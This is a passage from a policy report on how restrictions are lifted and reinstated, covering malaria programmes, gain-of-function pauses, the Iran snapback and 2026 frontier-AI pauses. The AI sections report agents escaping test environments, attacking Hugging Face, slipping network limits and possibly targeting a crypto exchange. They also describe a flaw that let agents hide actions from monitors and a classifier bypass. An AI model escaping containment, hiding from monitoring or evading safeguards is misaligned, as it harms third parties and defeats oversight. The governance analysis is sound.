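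The United States supplied the insecticide DDT for India's malaria eradication programme, which cut cases from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When American support ended, India could not buy or make enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 it fell more than 30 percent short of what it needed. Cases reached 6 million by 1976. In the western highlands of Kenya, the programme ended when WHO handed over the cost in 1957. National and local authorities could not realistically continue it, because spraying would have used up a district's entire health budget.

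Mauritius eliminated malaria, obtained official certification, and then stopped regular testing and reduced mosquito control. A natural disaster later created good conditions for transmission, and malaria returned.

These figures show what usually accompanied a resurgence, but not how often cuts led to one. Cohen and colleagues looked only for places where malaria came back, so their review leaves out countries that reduced their programmes safely. The evidence for causes is also thin, because only 45 of the 273 explanations in their sources came with detailed analysis. Weaker programmes were the cause given in 27 of those 45, a clear majority but a smaller share than 91 percent. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* adds that malaria need not return if a country has greatly reduced transmission, or improved diagnosis and treatment, and keeps those gains.

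Malaria control is easier to restart than type 2 polio vaccination, because spraying a house does not spread the disease. In Uganda, malaria rose quickly after a successful spraying programme ended, but spraying worked again when officials resumed it, and the delay had not made it more dangerous.

### Two pauses in virus research

The US government has had less trouble keeping the power to pause risky virus experiments. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Such work is a form of gain-of-function research, a broad term for studies that give an organism new or stronger abilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025)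 explains.

The pause lasted just over three years. During that time, officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits and designed a review system. They lifted the pause in December 2017, when the system was ready. From then on, a health department committee reviewed proposals for experiments likely to create more dangerous pandemic viruses, and the funding agency decided whether to pay for them.

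After the pause ended, the government was just as able to impose another, because its power came from controlling research money. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the United States, at least until a new policy was ready. Two days later, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting some new applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June, the NIH issued instructions about terminating or suspending existing projects.

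Six weeks is a short reinstatement lag, but it covers only the time from the decision to enforcement. The order came because a new administration took a different view of a risk that officials had known about for years, not because of a new accident. If one person can use a power quickly, a change of government will prompt its use as readily as a change in the danger.

The government was much slower to create the conditions for ending the second pause. Trump's order gave the White House science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. The office missed that deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The White House released the policy on July 28, 2026 (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

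The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turns part of the 2025 suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. Experiments that might fall under the ban can go ahead if an independent panel finds that they do not. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews. The guidance is due by mid-January 2027, about 20 months after the suspension began.

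The government therefore had the legal power to stop the research but not the staff and procedures to restart it. The new panel needs experts in more than a dozen fields, from microbiology to law enforcement, and none may have a conflict of interest. Some specialists question whether the panel is necessary. One told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards support safe science, and that officials should first identify the gap another committee would fill.

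The US policy on high-risk life sciences research also lets agency heads ask the panel for a decision within 30 days, instead of the usual 90, if a declared outbreak makes an experiment necessary. This keeps a legal way to resume the research, but a laboratory that had dismissed its virologists could not rebuild its team in a month.

The government's control over research through funding also has limits. The new policy requires universities that receive federal life sciences funding to look for dangerous experiments among their privately funded projects. It only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar rules, and according to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to stop private work. The government can pause this research within days because researchers depend on its grants, so it has the least power over researchers who don't depend on them.

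### How the Iran snapback works

Of the things needed to bring back a lifted UN Security Council measure, legal power is usually the hardest to keep. A new sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2015, any of those five countries could have blocked their return.

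The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran solved this problem with a snapback, which the UN Security Council adopted in Resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not pass one, the old sanctions returned.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback under Resolution 2231 |
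|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to keep sanctions lifted |
| Effect of a veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of a deadlock | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The snapback still depended on agreement about who could trigger it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in 2020. Most Council members held that the United States was no longer a participant, and the sanctions did not return.

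France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still participants when they triggered the snapback on August 28, 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received only four of the nine Council votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, the Council also rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend relief for six months, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. Six earlier sanctions resolutions took effect again on September 27, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*.

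The power to use the snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on October 18, 2025, so the three European governments had to start the 30-day process by September 18. They started it about three weeks before that deadline. An expiry date on a snapback gives its holders a reason to use it before they lose it, even if they would prefer to keep negotiating.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. In a UN transcript, Russia argues that the old sanctions resolutions lost their force in 2015 and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. The first point is weak, because Resolution 2231 ended the earlier resolutions on terms that allowed them to return. The second depends on whether the Europeans used the snapback properly. Russia and China say they did not, partly because they think the Europeans broke the deal themselves.

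According to Security Council Report (2026), which follows the Council's work, the European governments reply that their use of the snapback was valid and that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have therefore expired. No neutral judge can settle the question, because the Council interprets its own resolutions and governments on both sides have vetoes.

Governments that accept the snapback have acted on it. The European Union restored its own sanctions on September 29, 2025, two days after the UN measures returned. But the UN's system for finding violations has hardly worked. The Council needs consensus to appoint the chair of its Iran sanctions committee and an expert panel that would investigate evasion. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed panel members, but the Council never approved them. The dispute also held up appointments to other committees for eight months, the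 longest such delay in the Council's history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

The panel's mandate was due to expire on September 26, 2026. Nine days earlier, Russia and China vetoed a US resolution to extend it for a year, although 11 of the 15 members voted in favour. The US deputy ambassador said the experts would have exposed banned cooperation between Iran and its partners, while Russia's ambassador called the proposal legally baseless (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every country (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

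The 2015 negotiators protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the appointment of the people needed to monitor them. They could have reduced this weakness by writing into Resolution 2231 that the Secretary-General would appoint the panel, or that its members would take office automatically when the sanctions returned. The ten governments with a compute cap would have the same weakness if their snapback restored the cap but left them to agree on new inspectors.

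Since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency has also been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency put that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. The dispute in the Council did not cause this problem, and a working expert panel could not have solved it without access to the sites. But the lack of verification makes it harder to judge whether the sanctions are achieving anything.

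The United States now wants a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). In a recent precedent, a group of governments set up their own team after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence without the Security Council's approval, but governments that reject the sanctions can dismiss its findings as partisan.

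### Proving the response before lifting the measure

GPEI plans to eventually withdraw the remaining oral vaccine, which protects against types 1 and 3. The stakes are higher this time, because type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to show first that it can stop every persistent outbreak within six months. Countries would have to demonstrate this against real outbreaks while most children were still immune, as a written plan or a stockpile would not be enough.

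They also suggest withdrawing the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. In 2016 GPEI chose a single worldwide date for withdrawing the type 2 component, so that vaccine virus from countries still using it would not spread to children in countries that had stopped. A staged withdrawal brings back some of that risk, but officials could learn from the first regions and postpone withdrawal in the others if outbreaks followed.

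GPEI would define success and failure in advance, assess progress every three months and make a final judgement after two years. It would also commission critics of the withdrawal to write an alternative plan. The evaluators expect even the realistic options to need at least five years of maximal effort. A demanding test of readiness would also do harm, because the oral vaccine would go on paralysing some children during those years.

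Molodecky and Sutter recommend that GPEI commit to buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal, and restart that period after each outbreak, so that manufacturers have a reason to keep their production lines open and their staff employed. A similar commitment to buy insecticide would have helped India in 1965, when supplies ran short just as malaria reached its lowest level.

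## How AI restrictions were lifted in 2026

In 2026 a government and two companies restricted frontier AI, and some of those restrictions have already ended. These cases are a more direct guide to lifting AI restrictions than those from disease control and finance. The record is short and comes largely from the companies, but it shows who decided to lift each restriction, whether outsiders knew the condition for lifting it in advance, whether it was lifted in stages, and whether it could be reimposed.

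### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

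Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order, an export control, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

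The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they could not get from other models, and withdrawing Fable did little to stop them.

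This finding comes from the company that wanted the order lifted, but the government has published nothing to contradict it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a law article about halting AI systems, that the government has not published the order or stated its legal basis. Officials could still have made a reasonable case for a short suspension, because Fable had been public for only three days and a bypass that exposed minor abilities might have led to a more serious one.

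The government lifted the order in two stages. On June 26, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It removed the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which makes sense only because the government was selecting users it trusted.

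In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many, but even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose 100 out of a million coding requests use the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It would block 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless requests.

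Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable but makes the condition for lifting the order harder to identify. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the tests don't explain why the government found the model unacceptable on June 12 and acceptable on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which an outsider could not test.

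Perez correctly describes the restoration as sequenced and conditioned on evidence, but nobody had announced what evidence would be enough. The condition would fail Finke's test of verifiability because only Anthropic and the government could tell whether it had been met.

### What the government gained

When the order ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and assign staff to help test them.
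- It will tell them quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and it is unclear whether the government made any of it a condition. A follower of Higgs would notice that the restriction lasted only 18 days but left officials with more access to unreleased models than before. That access is also useful standby capacity, because officials who have already tested a model can judge a reported bypass more quickly.

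Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how far a bypass takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. A government could use such a scale to decide when to suspend a model and when to restore it. For now, developers are writing the scale, and Anthropic proposes it mainly as a guide to its own responses.

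The government can probably impose a similar order again. Bove sees a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares, because the government might be able to turn off the company's models whenever it sees fit. The models' weights never left Anthropic's control, so a new order could work as quickly as the first. But companies would have no better idea than before of what might prompt one. An executive order on frontier AI from earlier in June does not specify who may halt a deployment, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

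Anthropic objected that the June order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every company. Perez reports that OpenAI, under protest, delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request. The delay rested on voluntary agreements, so there was no order to lift or challenge.

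### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks) escaped an isolated test environment, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks from late July. OpenAI announced this pause on August 18, after it had ended, so the public had no chance to examine the condition for resuming.

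OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then lifted the pause in parts, with staff deciding separately when each type of work could resume. As with raising a compute cap in steps, the company used smaller reinforcement learning runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how the models behaved, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

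The new controls separated risky work more thoroughly from the internet, so that one compromised program should not be enough to let a model escape. For models above a certain level of ability, OpenAI also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. It estimates that this monitoring, a lasting replacement for a temporary restriction, uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

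The controls failed on September 20, 33 days after OpenAI announced them. An agent working on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again, though ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI again pauses frontier model training* (2026). This time OpenAI disclosed the pause while it was still in force, and said it would resume only after staff had confirmed that they had closed the gap and had attacked the system in further tests.

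The second escape showed that OpenAI had misjudged how well it could contain its models, and it suggests that the company resumed too early in August. But OpenAI's monitoring had improved. In July, Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later.

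Before resuming training on October 1, OpenAI blocked the agent's route at two independent points and barred internet access during training. It also decided to begin a new run, with more measures to keep the model to its task, rather than restart the affected one. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and corrected versions have since been released.

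OpenAI reported the block and the abandoned run in September, while training was still paused. It announced the restart, the break-out tests and the Brotli flaw on October 23, about three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review was separate from the work done during the pause, but its findings are a reason to want outside checks before a company resumes training.

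The decision to resume lay with OpenAI. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. All these people have duties to OpenAI, and waiting hurts the company. The framework requires safeguards even during development for models that reach its "Critical" level of danger. In August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might reach that level.

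OpenAI can reimpose a pause by internal order, as it did in September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safeguards for AI in development* (2026) reports that research now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

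### Anthropic's three voluntary limits

Anthropic had also cut back some of its work earlier in the year. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test environment. Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

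In November, Anthropic announced three further limits: a delay in pretraining its next model, a hold on general releases, and a trial 14-day waiting period. All three were still in place in early December, so they show how a company sets conditions but not yet how it lifts them.

The pretraining delay has a planned end date and a condition for ending. Training is due to start in January, but Anthropic will postpone it further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This avoids the main weakness of a sunset clause, because the delay need not end on schedule if the work is unfinished. The condition is a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had when it decided on the delay. Outsiders cannot measure this, so they will have to take the company's word for it.

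They also have trouble confirming that the delay is real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. It might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a large sacrifice just to disguise a routine gap. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

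Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Amodei is describing a commercial lead. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so the model they start training in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November.

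Lifland expects a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period, which applies to each model that advances the frontier, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. If Anthropic kept the waiting period in place the whole time AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The exact figures depend on a forecasting model of events that have not happened, but they illustrate why the length of a restriction is a poor guide to its effect. Two weeks without the best research tool may slow a developer more than six weeks without a new training run would.

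According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused general releases so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The hold is meant to last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. It protects people from misuse of new models but does not stop Anthropic from using those models itself. Once the 14 days have passed, its researchers could use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The hold could therefore widen the gap between the AI Anthropic has internally and the AI that outsiders can examine.

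### The cases compared

The table puts the same four questions to each restriction.

| Restriction | Who decides on lifting | Was the condition public beforehand? | Was lifting staged? | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | No | Yes, by type of user | A new order, on an unstated legal basis |
| OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI | No, not for the work that resumed first | Yes, by type of work | Internal order, used in September |
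| OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI | Yes, in general terms | No stages announced | Internal order |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic | Yes, in general terms | Not yet lifted | Postponement or internal order |
| Anthropic's release hold | Anthropic | Yes, in general terms | Not yet lifted | Internal order |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Yes, a fixed period | No, it ends at once for each model | Anthropic can extend it |

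Only the 14-day wait has a condition precise enough for an outsider to check, though they would need to know when the model finished training and how staff were using it. That condition is also the only one that does not depend on safety, because the wait ends after two weeks regardless of what Anthropic has learned about the model.

Lifting restrictions in stages was more common than setting clear conditions for lifting them. The US government and OpenAI both began by restoring the uses they trusted most, but neither said beforehand what conditions had to be met before moving to the next stage. England's roadmap also had vague tests, but it listed the steps and their earliest dates, so people could see when ministers departed from it.

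### Evidence from company-controlled pauses

The company pauses show that a large developer can stop frontier training and restart it within weeks. This is modest evidence against the fear that any pause would cause a long slump, though everyone expected these pauses to be short. A pause can also be useful if staff spend it attacking their own safeguards. OpenAI found and fixed flaws that might otherwise have let another model escape.

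The 2026 cases give little evidence of what a company would do if it could not meet its condition for lifting a restriction. OpenAI faced security faults that engineers could find and repair, and each general stop ended within about two weeks. A model that deceived its developers for reasons nobody understood would be a harder case. The company might have to wait for months while competitors caught up, and it could relax its condition at any time. Anthropic's earlier decision to drop its promise to pause shows how much a voluntary condition depends on what rivals are doing.

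A period without further announcements does not show that a company was right to resume. OpenAI's August decision to relax restrictions is the clearest case of one that went wrong, and the public knows this mainly because OpenAI reported the September escape. OpenAI's account may be incomplete. Kahn reports that Transluce AI, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and that OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

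A pause by one company is also a poor test of a pause by all of them. When OpenAI stopped for 11 days, its competitors could continue, so the pause weakened its competitive position somewhat. A rule that covered every frontier developer would remove this disadvantage, but it would need a way to confirm that each company had stopped and a body with the authority to let them all resume, and none of the pauses tested either of these.

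### What the law says about resuming

Existing law would have helped little with these decisions. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume, though some may cover part of this.

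The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Perez objects that such rules are rarely detailed enough to settle who may stop a system, when, and what counts as a safe state. In the United States, Congress has not created a general power to halt AI systems, and state laws deal mainly with reporting, assessment and disclosure.

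Lawmakers may have concentrated on stopping AI systems because it happens so seldom. Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. When a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually legal authority in cases of economic or social harm, and technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents under rules fixed in advance, so individual classifications may be wrong, but moderate errors would not change the finding that most systems were not stopped.

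Perez proposes a duty to keep AI agents stoppable, emergency authority to cut them off from the infrastructure they run on, and access for supervisors and independent evaluators to the evidence needed to justify a stop. That access would help in lifting restrictions, because supervisors need much the same evidence to judge whether a system can run again. It would also support the defined process that Amodei wants for government decisions to block models.

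A short rule in law could require any order against a model to name the official who can lift it, the tests the developer must pass and a date by which the government must reconsider. On June 12, officials could have kept the details of the bypass secret while announcing that Fable would return once independent testers found that its safeguards blocked, say, 99 percent of a set of attempts. Anthropic would have known what to build, and the public could have judged whether the government kept to its condition.

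## Whether an AI restriction could be reinstated in time

The US government's June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 worked because only Anthropic held the model's weights. If Anthropic had published them, people could have kept running the model on their own computers. Whether a restriction can be reinstated in time therefore depends partly on what people did while it was lifted and partly on how quickly officials act.

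### What officials can take back

The table sorts what a government might permit as it loosens AI restrictions.

| What people may do | Can officials reverse it later? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model on its developer's servers | Yes, quickly | The developer can close access |
| Train a larger model | Only until the run finishes | Nobody can prove that every copy of a finished model is gone |
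| Add chips to registered data centres | Mostly | Inspectors know where the chips are |
| Sell chips to many small buyers | With difficulty | Inspectors would have to find them |
| Publish training methods | No | Researchers cannot unlearn them |
| Publish model weights | No | Anyone may have a copy |

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. If they are stored at half a byte each, a common form of compression, they take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on an external hard drive.

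If a government decided that K3.1 Pro was too dangerous to use, it could order websites to remove the model's files and cloud companies to stop running it. That would deter casual users, but the government could not find every copy that people had already downloaded. Cutting off American chips would not stop people from running those copies either, because Huawei has announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems can run the model.

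Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot had to remove the material before release because a developer cannot add safeguards to copies on other people's computers. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further to try to restore the missing skills.

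Even an unpublished model may be impossible to take back. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Developers save many copies of a model during training and spread them across many chips. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not reliably prove this to a rival government. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors who can easily spot the training might never find a stolen copy in use.

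Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken governments' control and rates how reversible each one is. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and continued progress in training methods. He rates six others, such as losing track of existing chips, as difficult to reverse. The four he calls reversible are mostly political developments, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections. The ratings are his own judgement, but they suggest that officials should permit the publication of new models' weights last, if at all.

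Better training methods also weaken a cap that returns at its old level. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The ten governments' snapback restores a limit of 8 × 10²⁷ operations. If methods had improved threefold a year, the low end of that range, for two years since that limit last applied, a developer could use 8 × 10²⁷ operations to train a model that would once have needed 7.2 × 10²⁸. To restore the original protection, the governments would have to set the limit at about 9 × 10²⁶, lower than the cap they started with. A snapback should therefore restore a level of protection, with a formula or a technical body to translate it into a number of operations.

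### What a delay of four months allows

Developers can make models more capable during the reinstatement lag. METR measures ability partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the software tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

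At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, in four months. If a model could handle 27-hour tasks when the danger appeared, its successors could handle 58-hour tasks by the time the restriction worked again. The table shows the growth over other delays at the same rate.

| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | The ten governments' lag with a full inspectorate | 1.5 times |
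| 4 months | Their lag after dismissing most inspectors | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | The notice banks usually get of a higher capital buffer in Britain | 10 times |
| 18 months | The start-up time for most of the proposed SAFE AI Act | 32 times |

The estimates for longer delays assume that the trend continues, which is not guaranteed. The four-month estimate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put four-month growth between 2.0 and 2.4 times. The time horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

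Doubling the length of the tasks an AI can complete reflects a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling. Current models can complete tasks much longer than 30 minutes, so a 2.2-fold increase in task length probably reflects a real gain.

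In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice, comparing an estimate based on METR's tests with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the estimate was that leading models would succeed 80 percent of the time on 26.7-hour tasks, while the companies' own figures imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the test-based trend predicted.

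METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges part of this problem, noting that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. How much this matters to a regulator depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer network either works or doesn't, so it resembles METR's tasks more than everyday research does. If the danger requires a long, untidy project, such as secretly building a better AI, officials would have more time by Naam's figures.

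One way to shorten the lag is to keep the law and its regulator in place after a restriction is lifted. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month start-up delay would then be mostly a one-time delay, because the regulator would already have its rules and staff when a restriction had to return. If Congress let the law lapse after the danger fell and then passed it again, the country might have to wait another 18 months.

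Officials can also take longer to decide when they fear losing a race. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone reinstated a training pause, it could lose that lead in about seven months, so a president would probably hesitate. Finke mentions a design in which governments hold keys to one another's AI data centres, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would make enforcement almost immediate, but one government could also stop everyone's work over an unrelated dispute. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist.

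### How quickly developers can build

The research institute Epoch AI tracks AI data centres with satellite images and building permits. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a typical range of one to two years for building a large AI data centre and one to three years for a very large one. The exception is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI finished in 122 days, or about four months.

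The biggest AI data centers use a gigawatt of power or more, roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. They take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to Epoch figures cited in GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Getting electricity can take longer than construction. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the average wait for power in the United States is four years.

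Inspectors should have time to notice most new sites. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre takes 150 days to start operating after its roof is finished, because workers have to install and connect the equipment. If the ten governments spotted a site only when it had a roof, their 60-day lag would still leave them 90 days before it started operating. A site is harder to spot when a developer converts an existing building, as xAI did for Colossus. Detailed satellite images are also sporadic.

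These building times offer little protection once a cap has ended, because developers may already have enough chips and electricity for an oversized run. The governments would then have to act before the training finishes, perhaps 90 days after it starts. Full enforcement might take years if the reinstated cap required developers to move scattered chips into monitored data centres that had not yet been built.

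### The case for and against overhang

Overhang makes reinstatement harder because developers can do more in the first weeks after a cap ends. Nora Belrose, quoted by PauseAI, points out that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If chips kept improving at that rate during a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after 20.

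*Pause For Thought* explains why a sudden jump in AI capabilities could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years. When models improve gradually, developers can find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. After a jump, they may face a model far more powerful than any they have studied.

PauseAI replies that a pause should also cover research on better chips and training methods, and cites arguments that an overhang is unlikely to occur at all. Its wider pause would remove much of the overhang, but a ban on advanced chip research would burden many people who have nothing to do with frontier models, because that research also serves phones, games and scientific computing. PauseAI also concedes that limits on training methods would be harder to enforce than limits on hardware, which is easier to trace.

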